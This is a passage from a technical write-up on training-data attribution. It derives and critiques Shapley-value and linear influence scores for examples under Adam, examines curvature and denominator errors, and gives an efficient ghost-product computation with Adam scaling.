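For SGD with the first-order expansion, $C$ is zero and $a_i$ is the gradient descent score. Momentum makes $C$ nonzero, but each example's Shapley value is still $a_i$. The same holds for Adam with a frozen denominator, where $C$ is the learning rate times the dot product of $g_{\text{val}}$ with the history term, and $a_i$ is the linear score. AdamW's weight decay also goes into $C$. The linear score is thus the exact Shapley value of an approximate game with a frozen denominator and a linearized loss.

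The constant cancels only because the loss is a straight line. Wang and colleagues also give a second-order version that uses the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. To extend it to a step with momentum, write the parameter change as $h + \sum_{j\in S} d_j$, where $h$ is the movement with no examples and $d_j$ is the part due to example $j$. Averaging the marginal contributions gives

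$$\phi_i = -\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot d_i \;-\; d_i^{\top} H \Big(h + \tfrac12 \sum_{j=1}^{B} d_j\Big)$$

If $h$ is zero and the step is an SGD step, this is their second-order formula with the sign reversed. The other examples in the batch get half weight because each comes before $i$ in half of the orders. The history gets full weight because it is present before any example is added. A second-order score for Adam that omits $h$ therefore leaves out an interaction of the same kind as those it includes. For example, the utility in *OptiSelect* penalizes resemblance to examples already chosen, but not to the momentum.

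### A batch of two under Adam

With Adam's real denominator, the worth is not a constant plus a sum, so we have to average over the orders, which can be done by hand for a batch of two. We calculated the figures below ourselves, using the running example's settings: $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$, and previous moments of 0.02 and 0.01, ignoring $\epsilon$ and the bias corrections. The two gradients are 0.30 and −0.10, and the divisor stays at 2.

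Finding the Shapley values of the normalised update $u$ for one parameter is enough. In the first-order game, the worth is the learning rate times a sum of these updates over the parameters, each weighted by that parameter's validation gradient. Because Shapley values are additive, applying the same weighted sum and learning rate to the values of $u$ gives the values for the loss.

| Examples used | Batch gradient | First moment | Root of second moment | Normalised update |
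| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.018 | 0.0975 | 0.18468 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.033 | 0.1031 | 0.32015 |
| Second only | −0.05 | 0.013 | 0.0981 | 0.13251 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.1000 | 0.28000 |

The first example adds 0.13547 if it joins first and 0.14749 if it joins second, an average of 0.1415. The second example adds −0.05217 if it joins first and −0.04015 if it joins second, an average of −0.0462. The two averages sum to 0.0953, which equals the full update minus the empty-batch update (0.28000 − 0.18468).

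| Quantity | First example | Second example | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 0.1415 | −0.0462 | 0.0953 |
| Frozen score | 0.1500 | −0.0500 | 0.1000 |
| In-batch removal | 0.1475 | −0.0401 | 0.1073 |
| Exact derivative | 0.1290 | −0.0430 | 0.0860 |
| Solo update | 0.4057 | 0.0800 | 0.4857 |

(The totals are rounded separately.) The frozen scores are 6% and 8% too large in magnitude, and their total is 0.0047 too high, all of it from the empty batch. With both examples present, the squared batch gradient happens to equal the old second moment, so the frozen and real updates are both 0.28. With no examples, the real second moment decays to 0.0095 and the momentum produces an update of 0.1847, whereas the frozen denominator gives 0.1800. At Adam's default $\beta_2$ of 0.999, the Shapley values are 0.1498 and −0.0499, so the frozen scores are within 0.2% of them.

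The choice of divisor changes the values far more than freezing does. Averaging over the examples in each subset, instead of always dividing by 2, gives values of 0.2105 and −0.1152. These still sum to 0.0953, but they come from a different game, in which an example on its own has the weight of a whole batch. The frozen scores approximate the values only when the divisor is fixed.

### Theorem 4.1 of Ding and colleagues

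Ding and colleagues state the value of an example under Adam as their Theorem 4.1. With a fall in loss counted as positive, the value for one step is

$$\phi_i = \eta\; g_{\text{val}}\cdot \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

This is the effect of an entire Adam update. The proof expands the loss to first order, quotes Adam's update rule, and concludes that the expression above is the example's marginal contribution to every subset $S$ of the rest of the batch.

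The conclusion doesn't follow from the definition. A marginal contribution compares the update from $S$ plus the example with the update from $S$ alone, whereas the expression in the theorem compares an update with not moving at all. Under SGD the two comparisons agree when $S$ is empty, because a step with no data doesn't move the parameters, and linearity makes the example's contribution the same for every other $S$. Under Adam a step with no data still moves the parameters, by the learning rate times the 0.18468 in the first row of the table. This movement is the worth of the empty batch, and it cancels from every marginal contribution because both updates include it.

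The two-example batch shows how large the error can be. If $m_t$ and $v_t$ are the moments of the real batch, each example gets 0.28. The total is 0.56, twice the real update and almost six times the 0.0953 that the examples jointly add. Computing each example's moments from its own gradient, as Ding and colleagues do in their appendix, gives the solo updates of 0.4057 and 0.0800. The second example's value is then positive, although adding it to the batch lowers the update in either order. An example with a gradient of zero would get 0.1847, although with a fixed divisor it is a null player and its value should be zero.

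In the appendix, Ding and colleagues add a "fixed-state assumption", which amounts to freezing the denominator. This fixes the harder part of the problem, because one example no longer changes the scale applied to another. The game becomes a constant plus a sum, and the Shapley values need no averaging over orders. But the final formula still adds the history term to every example's score. In the two-example batch it gives 0.48 and 0.08, each of which includes 0.18 from momentum. Subtracting the 0.18 and dividing by the batch size gives 0.15 and −0.05, the frozen scores in the table.

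Dividing by the batch size without subtracting gives 0.24 and 0.04, which sum to the full update of 0.28. This method divides the momentum equally among all the examples, including null players, even though the sum looks like efficiency in its short form.

In *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) subtract the update that a zero gradient would produce from a candidate's AdamW update, and score the difference. For a batch of one, this difference in updates is exactly the Shapley value, even without freezing the denominator.

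### When the shared term matters

Within one step, the frozen history term adds the same constant to every example's score, so it doesn't change the ranking. It needn't affect random selection either. *OptiSelect* draws examples with probabilities proportional to an exponential of the score, so the constant multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

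The sign of a score is less robust, even within one step. In the two-example batch, the history term changes the second example's score from −0.05 to a positive number. This matters when zero is used as a cutoff. Wang and colleagues, for example, cleaned a pretraining corpus by removing the documents with negative values, about 16% of the total under their second-order score.

Summing over steps can also change the ranking. Suppose one example has a linear score of 0.02 in a step where the history term contributes 0.18, and another has a linear score of 0.10 in a later step where the history term contributes 0.01. Including the history term makes their totals 0.20 and 0.11, so the less helpful example ranks higher because of when training used it. This problem disappears if all the examples take part in the same steps, as in full-batch training. If the data is reshuffled for each pass, the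 history contributions are random and partly average out over many passes, but they can't average out in a run that uses each example only once.

Leaving out the history term also means that the values no longer sum to the fall in loss over the run, because part of every step's effect belongs to the empty batch. In the two-example batch, this part is 0.1847 out of 0.28, or about two-thirds. The momentum comes from examples in earlier batches, and a score that covers only the step in which an example was used omits that example's effect on later steps.

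## When the discarded terms are small

A linear score approximates the validation loss as linear over the distance the parameters move, and Adam's update as linear in the batch gradient. A small learning rate is a reason to trust only the first approximation, and a weaker reason than it seems.

### Curvature of the validation loss

Keeping one more term in the expansion of the validation loss gives

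$$\ell(\theta - \eta u) \approx \ell(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot u + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, u^{\top} H u$$

where $H$ is again the Hessian of the validation loss. The linear score discards the last term. Relative to the first-order term, its size is

$$\text{relative error} \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{u^{\top} H u}{g_{\text{val}}\cdot u}$$

For fixed parameters and a fixed direction, halving the learning rate halves this error. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) calls the second fraction the directional sharpness when the gradient and the Hessian both belong to the training loss. In the quadratic approximation, the loss starts to rise once $\eta$ exceeds a critical learning rate, equal to 2 divided by the directional sharpness. At that rate the relative error is 100%, because the curvature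 cancels the whole predicted fall in loss. Kalra and colleagues find the critical rate by trying steps of different lengths along the update, which takes five or six forward passes and no second derivatives. Dividing the actual learning rate by the critical one then gives a rough estimate of the relative error.

The calculation also works when the validation loss differs from the training loss, and the result can vary a lot between queries. Kalra and colleagues took update directions for the open language model OLMo-2 7B from mixtures of general web text and mathematics. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the critical learning rate for the loss on web text was about a tenth of the rate for the other tasks. For the same step, a first-order estimate would therefore have about ten times as much relative error for a web-text query as for a query from the other tasks.

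The second-order Shapley formula shows what curvature does to a single example's score. Rearranged, it is the first-order score with the validation gradient replaced by

$$g_{\text{val}} + H\Big(h + \tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{B} d_j\Big)$$

This expression is approximately the validation gradient after all of the movement from history and half of the movement from the batch. An example's score is therefore accurate if the validation gradient's components for the parameters that example affects change little during the step. If the momentum and the batch move the parameters in the same direction, the validation gradient just after the step is closer to this expression than the one just before.

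Wang and colleagues measured the error on GPT-2. For each batch, they drew 20 random subsets, took the step each subset would have produced, and compared the real change in validation loss with the estimate. They discarded 20% of the results as outliers because the relative error becomes very large when the real change is close to zero.

| Learning rate | First-order error | Second-order error |
| --- | --- | --- |
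| $10^{-3}$ | below 5% | below 2% |
| $10^{-4}$ | below 10% | below 4% |

The error should have fallen about tenfold at the lower learning rate, but the reported bound doubled. Wang and colleagues attribute this to numerical error, which matters more when the change in loss is tiny. That is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. Rounding noise would affect the first-order and second-order estimates alike, yet the second-order bound is still less than half the first-order one at the lower rate.

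These figures also can't be carried over to Adam, because the test used SGD steps. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of norm 1, an SGD step moves the parameters a distance of 0.001. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so an Adam step at the same learning rate would move them about 0.11 even if every normalised update were only 0.01, and about 2.6 if the normalised updates had a root mean square of 0.23.

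### Curvature grows when the learning rate is small

The error is proportional to the learning rate only if the curvature stays the same, but the curvature changes during training. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tracked the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction after rescaling each parameter by Adam's denominator. When they trained an image classifier with full-batch Adam and $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the sharpness rose to about $38/\eta$ and then stayed near that value, whichever learning rate $\eta$ they chose.

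The value 38 is a stability threshold. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with momentum and a fixed rescaling diverges if the curvature exceeds

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

which is $38/\eta$ when $\beta_1$ is 0.9. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the relative error ten times smaller at first. If training then carries on until the sharpness reaches its new threshold, the curvature in the sharpest direction has grown to match, and the advantage in that direction has gone.

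*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* points out that momentum raises the stability threshold 19-fold, but this doesn't make a first-order estimate of the loss change 19 times more accurate. At the threshold, the parameter jumps back and forth across the bottom of a valley, so its gradient changes sign at every step. Averaging this alternating gradient with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ shrinks it to one-nineteenth of its size. Each step is then 19 times shorter relative to the gradient, which is just long enough to reach the mirror-image point on the other side of the valley, where the loss is the same. The first-order estimate therefore predicts a fall in loss that doesn't happen. The validation gradient may also change sign in that direction, and an example's score would then have opposite signs before and after the step.

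The evidence is weaker for ordinary training with small batches. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image classifier at three batch sizes and found that the preconditioned sharpness stayed below the full-batch threshold, and further below it with smaller batches. In translation models, the sharpness reached the threshold with batches of 10,240 but stopped just short with batches of 1,024. In both cases, raising the learning rate during warm-up pushed the sharpness down. Even with full batches, the sharpness sometimes levelled off early at extremely small learning rates.

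Sharpness also measures curvature in the most curved direction, and the step may have only a small component in that direction. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives an extreme example in which one of two parameters always has a gradient of zero. Its second moment decays towards zero, so its rescaled curvature grows until only $\epsilon$ limits it. The preconditioned sharpness can then stay far above the threshold, although this parameter never moves and has no effect on the loss. Kalra and colleagues show that, for an Adam-like optimiser without momentum, the directional sharpness is an average of the rescaled curvatures, with weights that depend on how much of the gradient lies in each direction. It can therefore be much lower than the largest rescaled curvature.

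Measurements along the actual step are more relevant, and they suggest that curvature is not negligible. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters, the curvature along the update generally stayed close to the level at which the curvature term cancels the first-order fall in loss. The optimiser was Muon, which normalises whole weight matrices instead of single parameters, but control runs with SGD also came close to this level. The updates did not reverse from one step to the next. Without momentum, the median cosines between successive updates were between −0.05 and −0.03, whereas exact reversal would give −1.

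For AdamW, Kalra and colleagues tracked directional sharpness in GPT-style models and found that it oscillated below the stability threshold while the learning rate was constant, then rose as the learning rate decayed. Staying below this threshold does little to show that the curvature term is small, because the threshold includes the factor for momentum. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, directional sharpness at the threshold would make the curvature term 19 times the first-order term. In OLMo-2 7B, the critical sharpness (2 divided by the critical learning rate) fell early and then kept rising through pretraining while the learning rate decayed, so growing curvature at least partly offset the shrinking learning rate.

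This may also explain why Wang and colleagues found such small errors. They trained GPT-2 with AdamW, so its curvature had adjusted to AdamW's steps. They then measured the error for SGD steps, which the model had never taken. Finding the error under Adam would require repeating the measurement with Adam's updates.

### The response of Adam's denominator

The second approximation concerns how the normalised update $u$ depends on the batch gradient. The learning rate multiplies $u$ afterwards, so at a given step it scales the kept and neglected parts equally and their ratio does not change. Consistent with this, Deng and colleagues found that their derivative-based scores ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly on small digit classifiers when very few training steps remained, whether the learning rate was $10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-3}$.

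What freezing the denominator neglects is the second part of the exact derivative. Dividing that part by the first, and writing $\hat v_t$ for the new second moment, gives

$$\frac{\text{neglected part}}{\text{kept part}} = \frac{k}{b}\cdot u\cdot\frac{g}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1-\beta_2}{1-\beta_1}\cdot u\cdot\frac{g}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}}$$

where the arrow gives the value late in training. The last factor is the batch gradient relative to its running root mean square. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the prefactor is 0.01 if $\beta_2$ is 0.999 and 0.5 if it is 0.95. In the running example, $u$ is 0.28 and the gradient has exactly its typical size, which gives the corrections of 0.28% and 14% found earlier.

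This ratio is exact if one freezes the denominator at $\hat v_t$. Freezing it at $\hat v_{t-1}$ adds further error when the gradient is unusually large or small. For a gradient three times its typical size, the new denominator is 18% larger than the old one if $\beta_2$ is 0.95, but only 0.4% larger if $\beta_2$ is 0.999.

How large the ratio usually is depends on whether successive gradients agree. Suppose that a parameter's batch gradients are independent noise with mean zero and constant variance. The variance of the first moment is then a fraction $(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)$ of the gradient's variance, so $u$ has a root mean square of

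$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1}{1.9}} \approx 0.23$$

If the noise is Gaussian and we ignore fluctuations in the second moment, the neglected part is typically about 13% of the kept part when $\beta_2$ is 0.95 and 0.3% when it is 0.999. If the gradient is constant, $u$ and the relative gradient are both 1, and the neglected part is 50% of the kept part when $\beta_2$ is 0.95 and 1% when it is 0.999. Freezing would double the derivative in the 50% case.

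Spikes are worse, though there is a limit to how large the relative gradient can become. Since the new second moment contains $(1-\beta_2)g^2$, the ratio $g/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ can't exceed $1/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ late in training, which is 4.5 when $\beta_2$ is 0.95 and 32 when it is 0.999. (Deng and colleagues take 1 as the limit when they estimate the error of their own method, but 1 is only its typical size.)

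Cohen and colleagues describe how such spikes can arise, using 200 steps of full-batch training with a small learning rate. Whenever the preconditioned sharpness crossed the threshold, the parameters began to oscillate and the gradients grew explosively. The large gradients raised Adam's second moment, which brought the preconditioned sharpness back down, and the cycle started again. Both approximations become less reliable during these episodes because the curvature is at the threshold and the denominator is changing quickly.

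The same paper also has evidence for freezing the denominator. On a quadratic loss, Adam with a permanently fixed denominator becomes unstable exactly when the rescaled curvature exceeds $38/\eta$. Under real Adam, the rescaled curvature levelled off close to that value, even when Cohen and colleagues lowered $\beta_2$ to 0.9. A fixed denominator therefore predicts Adam's stability well over short stretches. Over longer stretches, the unrescaled curvature kept rising under real Adam after training reached the threshold, whereas it almost stopped growing with a fixed denominator. Stability is also a property of the whole update, so these results don't show how accurately a frozen score divides the update among examples.

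### Solo updates and batch size

For the solo update, what matters is a single example's gradient, which is usually much larger than the batch average. If the per-example gradients are mostly independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, averaging $B$ of them gives a batch gradient with variance $\sigma^2/B$. Adam's second moment settles near that value, while the square of one example's gradient is about $\sigma^2$. The term that Ding and colleagues treat as a small addition to the second moment is, relative to the second moment itself, about

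$$\frac{(1-\beta_2)\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2/B} = (1-\beta_2)\,B$$

The table shows this expansion parameter and how much too large the frozen solo update is, for an example whose squared gradient equals $\sigma^2$.

| $\beta_2$ | Batch size | Expansion parameter | Frozen update divided by exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.999 | 16 | 0.016 | 1.007 |
| 0.999 | 1,024 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| 0.95 | 16 | 0.8 | 1.32 |
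| 0.95 | 1,024 | 51 | 7.2 |

A batch of 16 with $\beta_2$ at 0.95, as in the GPT-2 training run of Wang and colleagues, already gives an expansion parameter of 0.8. Keeping the Taylor correction that Ding and colleagues drop wouldn't fix the approximation when the parameter is larger. The correction multiplies the frozen update by 1 minus half the expansion parameter, so it reverses the update's sign once the parameter exceeds 2. In the last row, it would multiply the frozen update by about −25.

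These numbers depend on how noisy the gradients are. If all the examples had the same gradient, the squared gradient of each would equal the second moment, and the expansion parameter would be $1-\beta_2$ for any batch size. Real parameters lie between these two cases, and those with the noisiest gradients have the largest errors.

For in-batch removal, by contrast, the derivative is more accurate when the batch is larger, as the earlier batch of 400 showed. Under the same noise, one example contributes about $1/\sqrt{B}$ of the batch gradient's typical size, or 25% for a batch of 16 and 3% for a batch of 1,024. A test that compares the linear score with solo updates could therefore make the score look worse as batches grow, even though removal is no harder to approximate.

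### The measured size of the update

Independent Gaussian noise would give $u$ a median magnitude of about 0.15. Ding and colleagues cite a median of about 0.01, roughly 15 times smaller, to support dropping the higher-order terms.

There are several possible reasons for a small $u$. Gradients that change sign at every step largely cancel in the first moment, leaving a $u$ of about 0.05. A parameter with rare large gradients has, at most steps, a small first moment and a second moment that is still high from the last large gradient. When a parameter's gradients are comparable to $\epsilon$, the $\epsilon$ in the denominator shrinks $u$ directly. Alternating gradients are typical of directions with high curvature, so a small $u$ can accompany a poor approximation of the loss.

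The measurement supports freezing for approximating the exact derivative. For a parameter with $u = 0.01$ and a gradient of typical size, the neglected part is only 0.5% of the kept part when $\beta_2$ is 0.95. But the median gives little information about the parameters with large updates, and a few parameters with large gradients can dominate a score, since it is a dot product.

A small $u$ offers even less support for the solo update, because the relative change in the second moment depends on the square of one example's gradient, while $u$ depends on an average over the batch and past steps. With a batch of 16, $\beta_2$ at 0.95 and noisy gradients, the frozen solo update is about 32% too large even for a parameter whose $u$ is exactly zero.

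### The first steps of training

Both moments start at zero, so early in training the current gradient counts for much more than it does later. The prefactor $k/b$ shows how slowly this wears off:

| Step | Prefactor, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | Prefactor, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.50 |

The default $\beta_2$ gives its full advantage only after more than a thousand steps, and many fine-tuning runs are shorter than that. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 512 examples in batches of 8, which is 64 steps. With their $\beta_2$ of 0.999, the prefactor is still 0.16 at the last step. They didn't freeze the denominator, but doing so in a run this short would be less accurate than the default $\beta_2$ might suggest.

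With $\epsilon$ included, the derivative of the first update is $\epsilon/(|g|+\epsilon)^2$, or about one millionth for a gradient of 0.1 and the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$. Freezing the denominator at its previous value fails at this step because there is no previous value, and the bias correction would divide zero by zero. If the code uses a second moment of zero, the denominator is just $\epsilon$, and a gradient of 0.1 gives an update of ten million instead of 1. In a score summed over the run, that single step could outweigh all the others.

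Freezing the second moment at its current value instead works surprisingly well. The denominator is then $|g|$, and the examples' shares add up to the real update. In the earlier batch of two, with gradients of 3 and −1, the shares are 1.5 and −0.5. These are also the exact Shapley values of the first update, although the derivative is zero for both examples.

The problem persists in a milder form at the second step, because the previous denominator comes from only one batch. With Gaussian noise, about 8% of parameters will have had a first gradient below a tenth of its typical size. If the second gradient is of typical size, freezing the denominator at its previous value gives such a parameter more than seven times the weight that the current value would. When Ding and colleagues tested the first ten steps, the approximate scores agreed noticeably less well with the exact ones than in their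 other tests.

Learning-rate warm-up limits the error that early steps add to a summed score. If the rate rises linearly over 2,000 steps, as in the GPT-2 run of Wang and colleagues, the rates for the first 100 steps add up to only two and a half times the full rate. But warm-up can't compensate for a weight that is wrong by a factor of ten million, so a score that freezes the previous second moment should leave out the first step or treat it separately.

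### Epsilon and gradient clipping

The ratio of the neglected part to the kept part accounts for $\epsilon$, because $u$ includes it. A larger $\epsilon$ makes $u$ smaller and the frozen denominator more accurate. When $\epsilon$ is much larger than the square root of the second moment, the denominator is nearly constant and the update is almost exactly linear in the gradient.

The frozen score can give too much influence to parameters that have gone a long time without a gradient, such as the weights for a rare word in a language model's input layer, if the output layer doesn't share them. While the word is absent, the second moment decays. With $\beta_2$ at 0.95, the denominator falls to a tenth of its size in about 90 steps. If the word then returns with a gradient of its usual size, that gradient immediately raises the denominator. The frozen score leaves out this rise, so it gives these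 weights 2.4 times too much influence. With the default $\beta_2$, an equal fall takes about 4,600 steps and the overestimate is only 5%. The error grows with longer absences, until $\epsilon$ stops the denominator from falling further.

Gradient clipping interferes with additivity in a different way. The usual method computes the norm of the whole batch gradient $g$ and, if the norm exceeds a limit $C$, multiplies the gradient by $C/\lVert g\rVert$ before passing it to the optimiser. Wang and colleagues used a limit of 1 for GPT-2, as did Deng and colleagues for Llama. The derivations by Deng and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues start from the unclipped gradient, so they don't include this factor.

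The clipping factor depends on every example in the batch. Suppose a batch has two examples with gradients $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, and the norm limit is 1. The average is $(2,\ 1.5)$, with norm 2.5, which clipping reduces to $(0.8,\ 0.6)$. Removing the second example's share leaves $(2,\ 0)$, which clipping reduces to $(1,\ 0)$. The second example therefore lowers the first coordinate of the clipped gradient by 0.2, although its own gradient is zero in that coordinate.

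A linear score can treat the clipping factor as fixed, in the same way as the denominator. Each example's gradient must then be multiplied by the factor for that step. Leaving the factor out doesn't change the ranking within a step, but it gives clipped steps too much weight in a sum over the run. The exact derivative goes further and removes the part of each example's gradient that is parallel to the batch gradient, since lengthening a gradient that is already over the limit has no effect:

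$$\frac{d}{dw}\left(\frac{C\,g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right) = \frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert}\left(\frac{g_i}{B} - \frac{g\cdot g_i}{B\,\lVert g\rVert^2}\; g\right)$$

At a clipped step, an example whose gradient points in exactly the same direction as the batch gradient has a derivative of zero, but a score that treats the clipping factor as fixed can rank it first.

Clipping makes it more accurate to treat Adam's denominator as fixed during gradient spikes. Suppose the batch gradient's norm is normally just under the clipping limit, and every coordinate suddenly becomes ten times as large. Clipping scales the gradient back to about its usual size before it enters Adam's moments, so the denominator hardly changes.

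## Computing the scores without storing per-example gradients

A linear score needs the gradient of each training example, but in ordinary training, backpropagation adds up the gradients of a batch as it goes, so only their average reaches the optimiser. For GPT-2, storing one gradient in 32-bit numbers takes 0.5 GB, and storing a separate gradient for each example in a batch of 16 takes 7.9 GB. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the same batch would take 448 GB.

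Each score is a single number, however, and one can compute it without storing these gradients in full. The best-known shortcut, the ghost product, works for gradient descent scores but doesn't work with Adam's scaling. A simple change fixes this, and for long texts the changed version needs less computation than the original.

### The gradient of a linear layer

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a weight matrix $\Theta$. A layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs does this at each of the $L$ tokens of an example. Write $x_{i,p}$ for the layer's input at token $p$ of example $i$, and $\delta_{i,p}$ for the output gradient, which is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the layer's output at that token. By the chain rule, the example's gradient for the weight matrix is

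$$G_i = \sum_{p=1}^{L} \delta_{i,p}\, x_{i,p}^{\top}$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is the $r$th output gradient times the $c$th input. Backpropagation already computes both vectors for every token of every example, so a training step produces all the ingredients of $G_i$. (If the code averages the loss over the batch, the output gradients already contain the factor $1/B$.)

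### The ordinary ghost product

The dot product of two matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For two outer products, this sum splits into two ordinary dot products:

$$\sum_{r,c} (\delta_r x_c)(\delta'_r x'_c) = (\delta\cdot\delta')\,(x\cdot x')$$

Applying this to every pair of tokens gives the gradient descent score for one layer:

$$\langle G_i, G_{\text{val}}\rangle = \sum_{p}\sum_{q} \big(\delta_{i,p}\cdot\delta_{\text{val},q}\big)\big(x_{i,p}\cdot x_{\text{val},q}\big)$$

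The full score is the sum over layers. Wang and colleagues call this a ghost dot-product because neither gradient is stored in memory. They adapted it from ghost clipping, a method for finding the length of each example's gradient in privacy-preserving training.

They also avoid a separate backward pass for the validation example by adding it to the training batch and backpropagating the sum of all the losses. This works because one example's loss doesn't depend on another example's layer outputs. The parameter update must exclude the validation example, so they rebuild the batch gradient from the training examples' layer inputs and output gradients, which they already have.

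### Adding Adam's scaling

Let $D$ be the matrix of Adam's frozen scaling factors for the layer, with one value of $1/(\sqrt{\hat v_{t-1}}+\epsilon)$ per weight. Apart from a constant that all the examples share, the layer's contribution to the linear score is

$$\langle G_{\text{val}},\; D\odot G_i\rangle = \langle D\odot G_{\text{val}},\; G_i\rangle$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The scaling can go on either side, but on both sides it breaks the outer product. Row $r$ and column $c$ now have the extra factor $D_{rc}$, which in general isn't a row factor times a column factor, so the sum no longer splits into two dot products.

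The repair is to form the scaled validation gradient $R = D\odot G_{\text{val}}$ once for the layer and leave only the training example as a sum of outer products:

$$\langle R, G_i\rangle = \sum_{p=1}^{L} \delta_{i,p}^{\top}\, R\, x_{i,p}$$

Each token contributes one term, the dot product of $R$ times its layer input with its output gradient, and the identity sums these terms over the example's tokens. *dattri-LLM* uses the terms to show which tokens of a training text contribute most to its score. Its matrix $R$ is either the plain validation gradient or that gradient rescaled by an estimate of the loss's curvature, but the identity holds for any fixed matrix.

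A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to check the method. (The numbers are invented.) Suppose the validation example has one token, with input $(1, 3)$ and output gradient $(1, 2)$, and the training example has input $(1, -1)$ and output gradient $(2, 1)$. The ordinary ghost product is $(2+2)\times(1-3) = -8$. Now suppose the first weight usually has gradients of about 0.1 and the other three have gradients of about 1. Adam's scaling multiplies the first entry of the validation gradient by 10:

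$$G_{\text{val}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 2 & 6\end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad R = \begin{pmatrix}10 & 3\\ 2 & 6\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of $R$ are no longer multiples of each other, so $R$ isn't an outer product. Multiplying it by the training input gives $(7, -4)$, and the dot product with $(2, 1)$ is 10, so the example helps under Adam even though it hurts under gradient descent.

Ding and colleagues don't explain this step. They derive the scaled gradient term and then say that the standard ghost product can compute it. But the product they defined earlier has no scaling in it, and it covers only one input vector per example, whereas a text has one per token. Taken literally, it gives the −8 above, which is the gradient descent score. Their code may have handled the scaling in some other way.

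The contraction with $R$ also gives the derivative score if $D$ is replaced with the slopes $du/dg$ from the exact derivative, and this takes almost the same amount of computation. The slopes depend on the batch gradient, so the layer's batch gradient has to be complete first. If the training code clips gradients, the clipping factor has to be known as well.

The contraction also makes shared weights easier to handle. GPT-2 uses one matrix for its input embeddings and output layer, and this matrix holds about 31% of the parameters. An example's gradient for it is the sum of two parts, one from each use. The ordinary ghost product must therefore include cross terms between the two parts, whereas $R$ can be applied to each part separately and the results added.

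### Scoring in forward mode

Put the matrices $R$ for all the layers together, along with the scaled validation gradients of the remaining parameters, into one long vector $r = g_{\text{val}}/(\sqrt{\hat v_{t-1}}+\epsilon)$. Apart from the shared constant, the score of example $i$ is then

$$g_i\cdot r = \left.\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\ell(\theta+\alpha r,\, z_i)\right|_{\alpha=0}$$

This is a directional derivative, the rate at which the training example's loss rises as the parameters move along the scaled validation gradient. Forward-mode differentiation computes it without backpropagating through the training examples. Alongside every intermediate value, it calculates that value's rate of change, marked here with a dot. For a linear layer the rule is

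$$\dot y = \Theta\,\dot x + R\,x$$

and the rates that come out at the end are the scores, one for each example's loss. Simply evaluating each loss at $\theta$ and again at $\theta + \alpha r$ for a small $\alpha$ gives an approximate version, although rounding error becomes a problem if $\alpha$ is too small.

Forward mode needs the validation gradient in advance, so it can't use the trick of adding the validation example to the batch. If training uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, the scoring pass must switch off the same parts.

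The amount of computation each method adds depends on whether a backward pass is already being run. During training, contracting with $R$ adds one matrix product per linear layer, and forward mode adds two. For candidates that may never enter training, both methods need three products per layer. Forward mode computes $\Theta x$, $\Theta\dot x$ and $Rx$, while the contraction computes $\Theta x$, $Rx$ and the gradient that the layer passes back to its input. In this case, forward mode uses less memory because it doesn't have to keep the layer inputs for a backward pass.

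In the second case, the contraction doesn't need the weight gradients. *dattri-LLM* has an optional mode that skips computing them when the model isn't training. In tests on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, leaving this mode off made the library's attribution methods 7–19% slower.

### How much arithmetic each method needs

We counted multiplications for texts of 1,024 tokens and one layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a common size in GPT-2. The layer's weight matrix has 589,824 entries.

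| Method | Per training example | Once per layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ghost product (unscaled) | 1.61 billion | none |
| Contraction with $R$ | 0.60 billion | 0.60 billion |
| Forward mode, beyond the usual forward pass | 1.21 billion | 0.60 billion |
| Explicit gradient $G_i$, then dot product with $R$ | 0.60 billion | 0.60 billion |
| Scaled product over all token pairs | over 600 billion | none |

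The ordinary ghost product compares all 1,048,576 pairs of tokens, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length, whereas the contraction's cost is proportional to the length. They break even at

$$L = \frac{d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}}{d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}}}$$

which is 384 tokens for this layer. At 1,024 tokens the repaired version costs only three-eighths as much as the unscaled product it replaces. At 128 tokens it costs three times as much. Since $R$ can equally be the unscaled validation gradient, the contraction is also the cheaper way to compute gradient descent scores for long texts.

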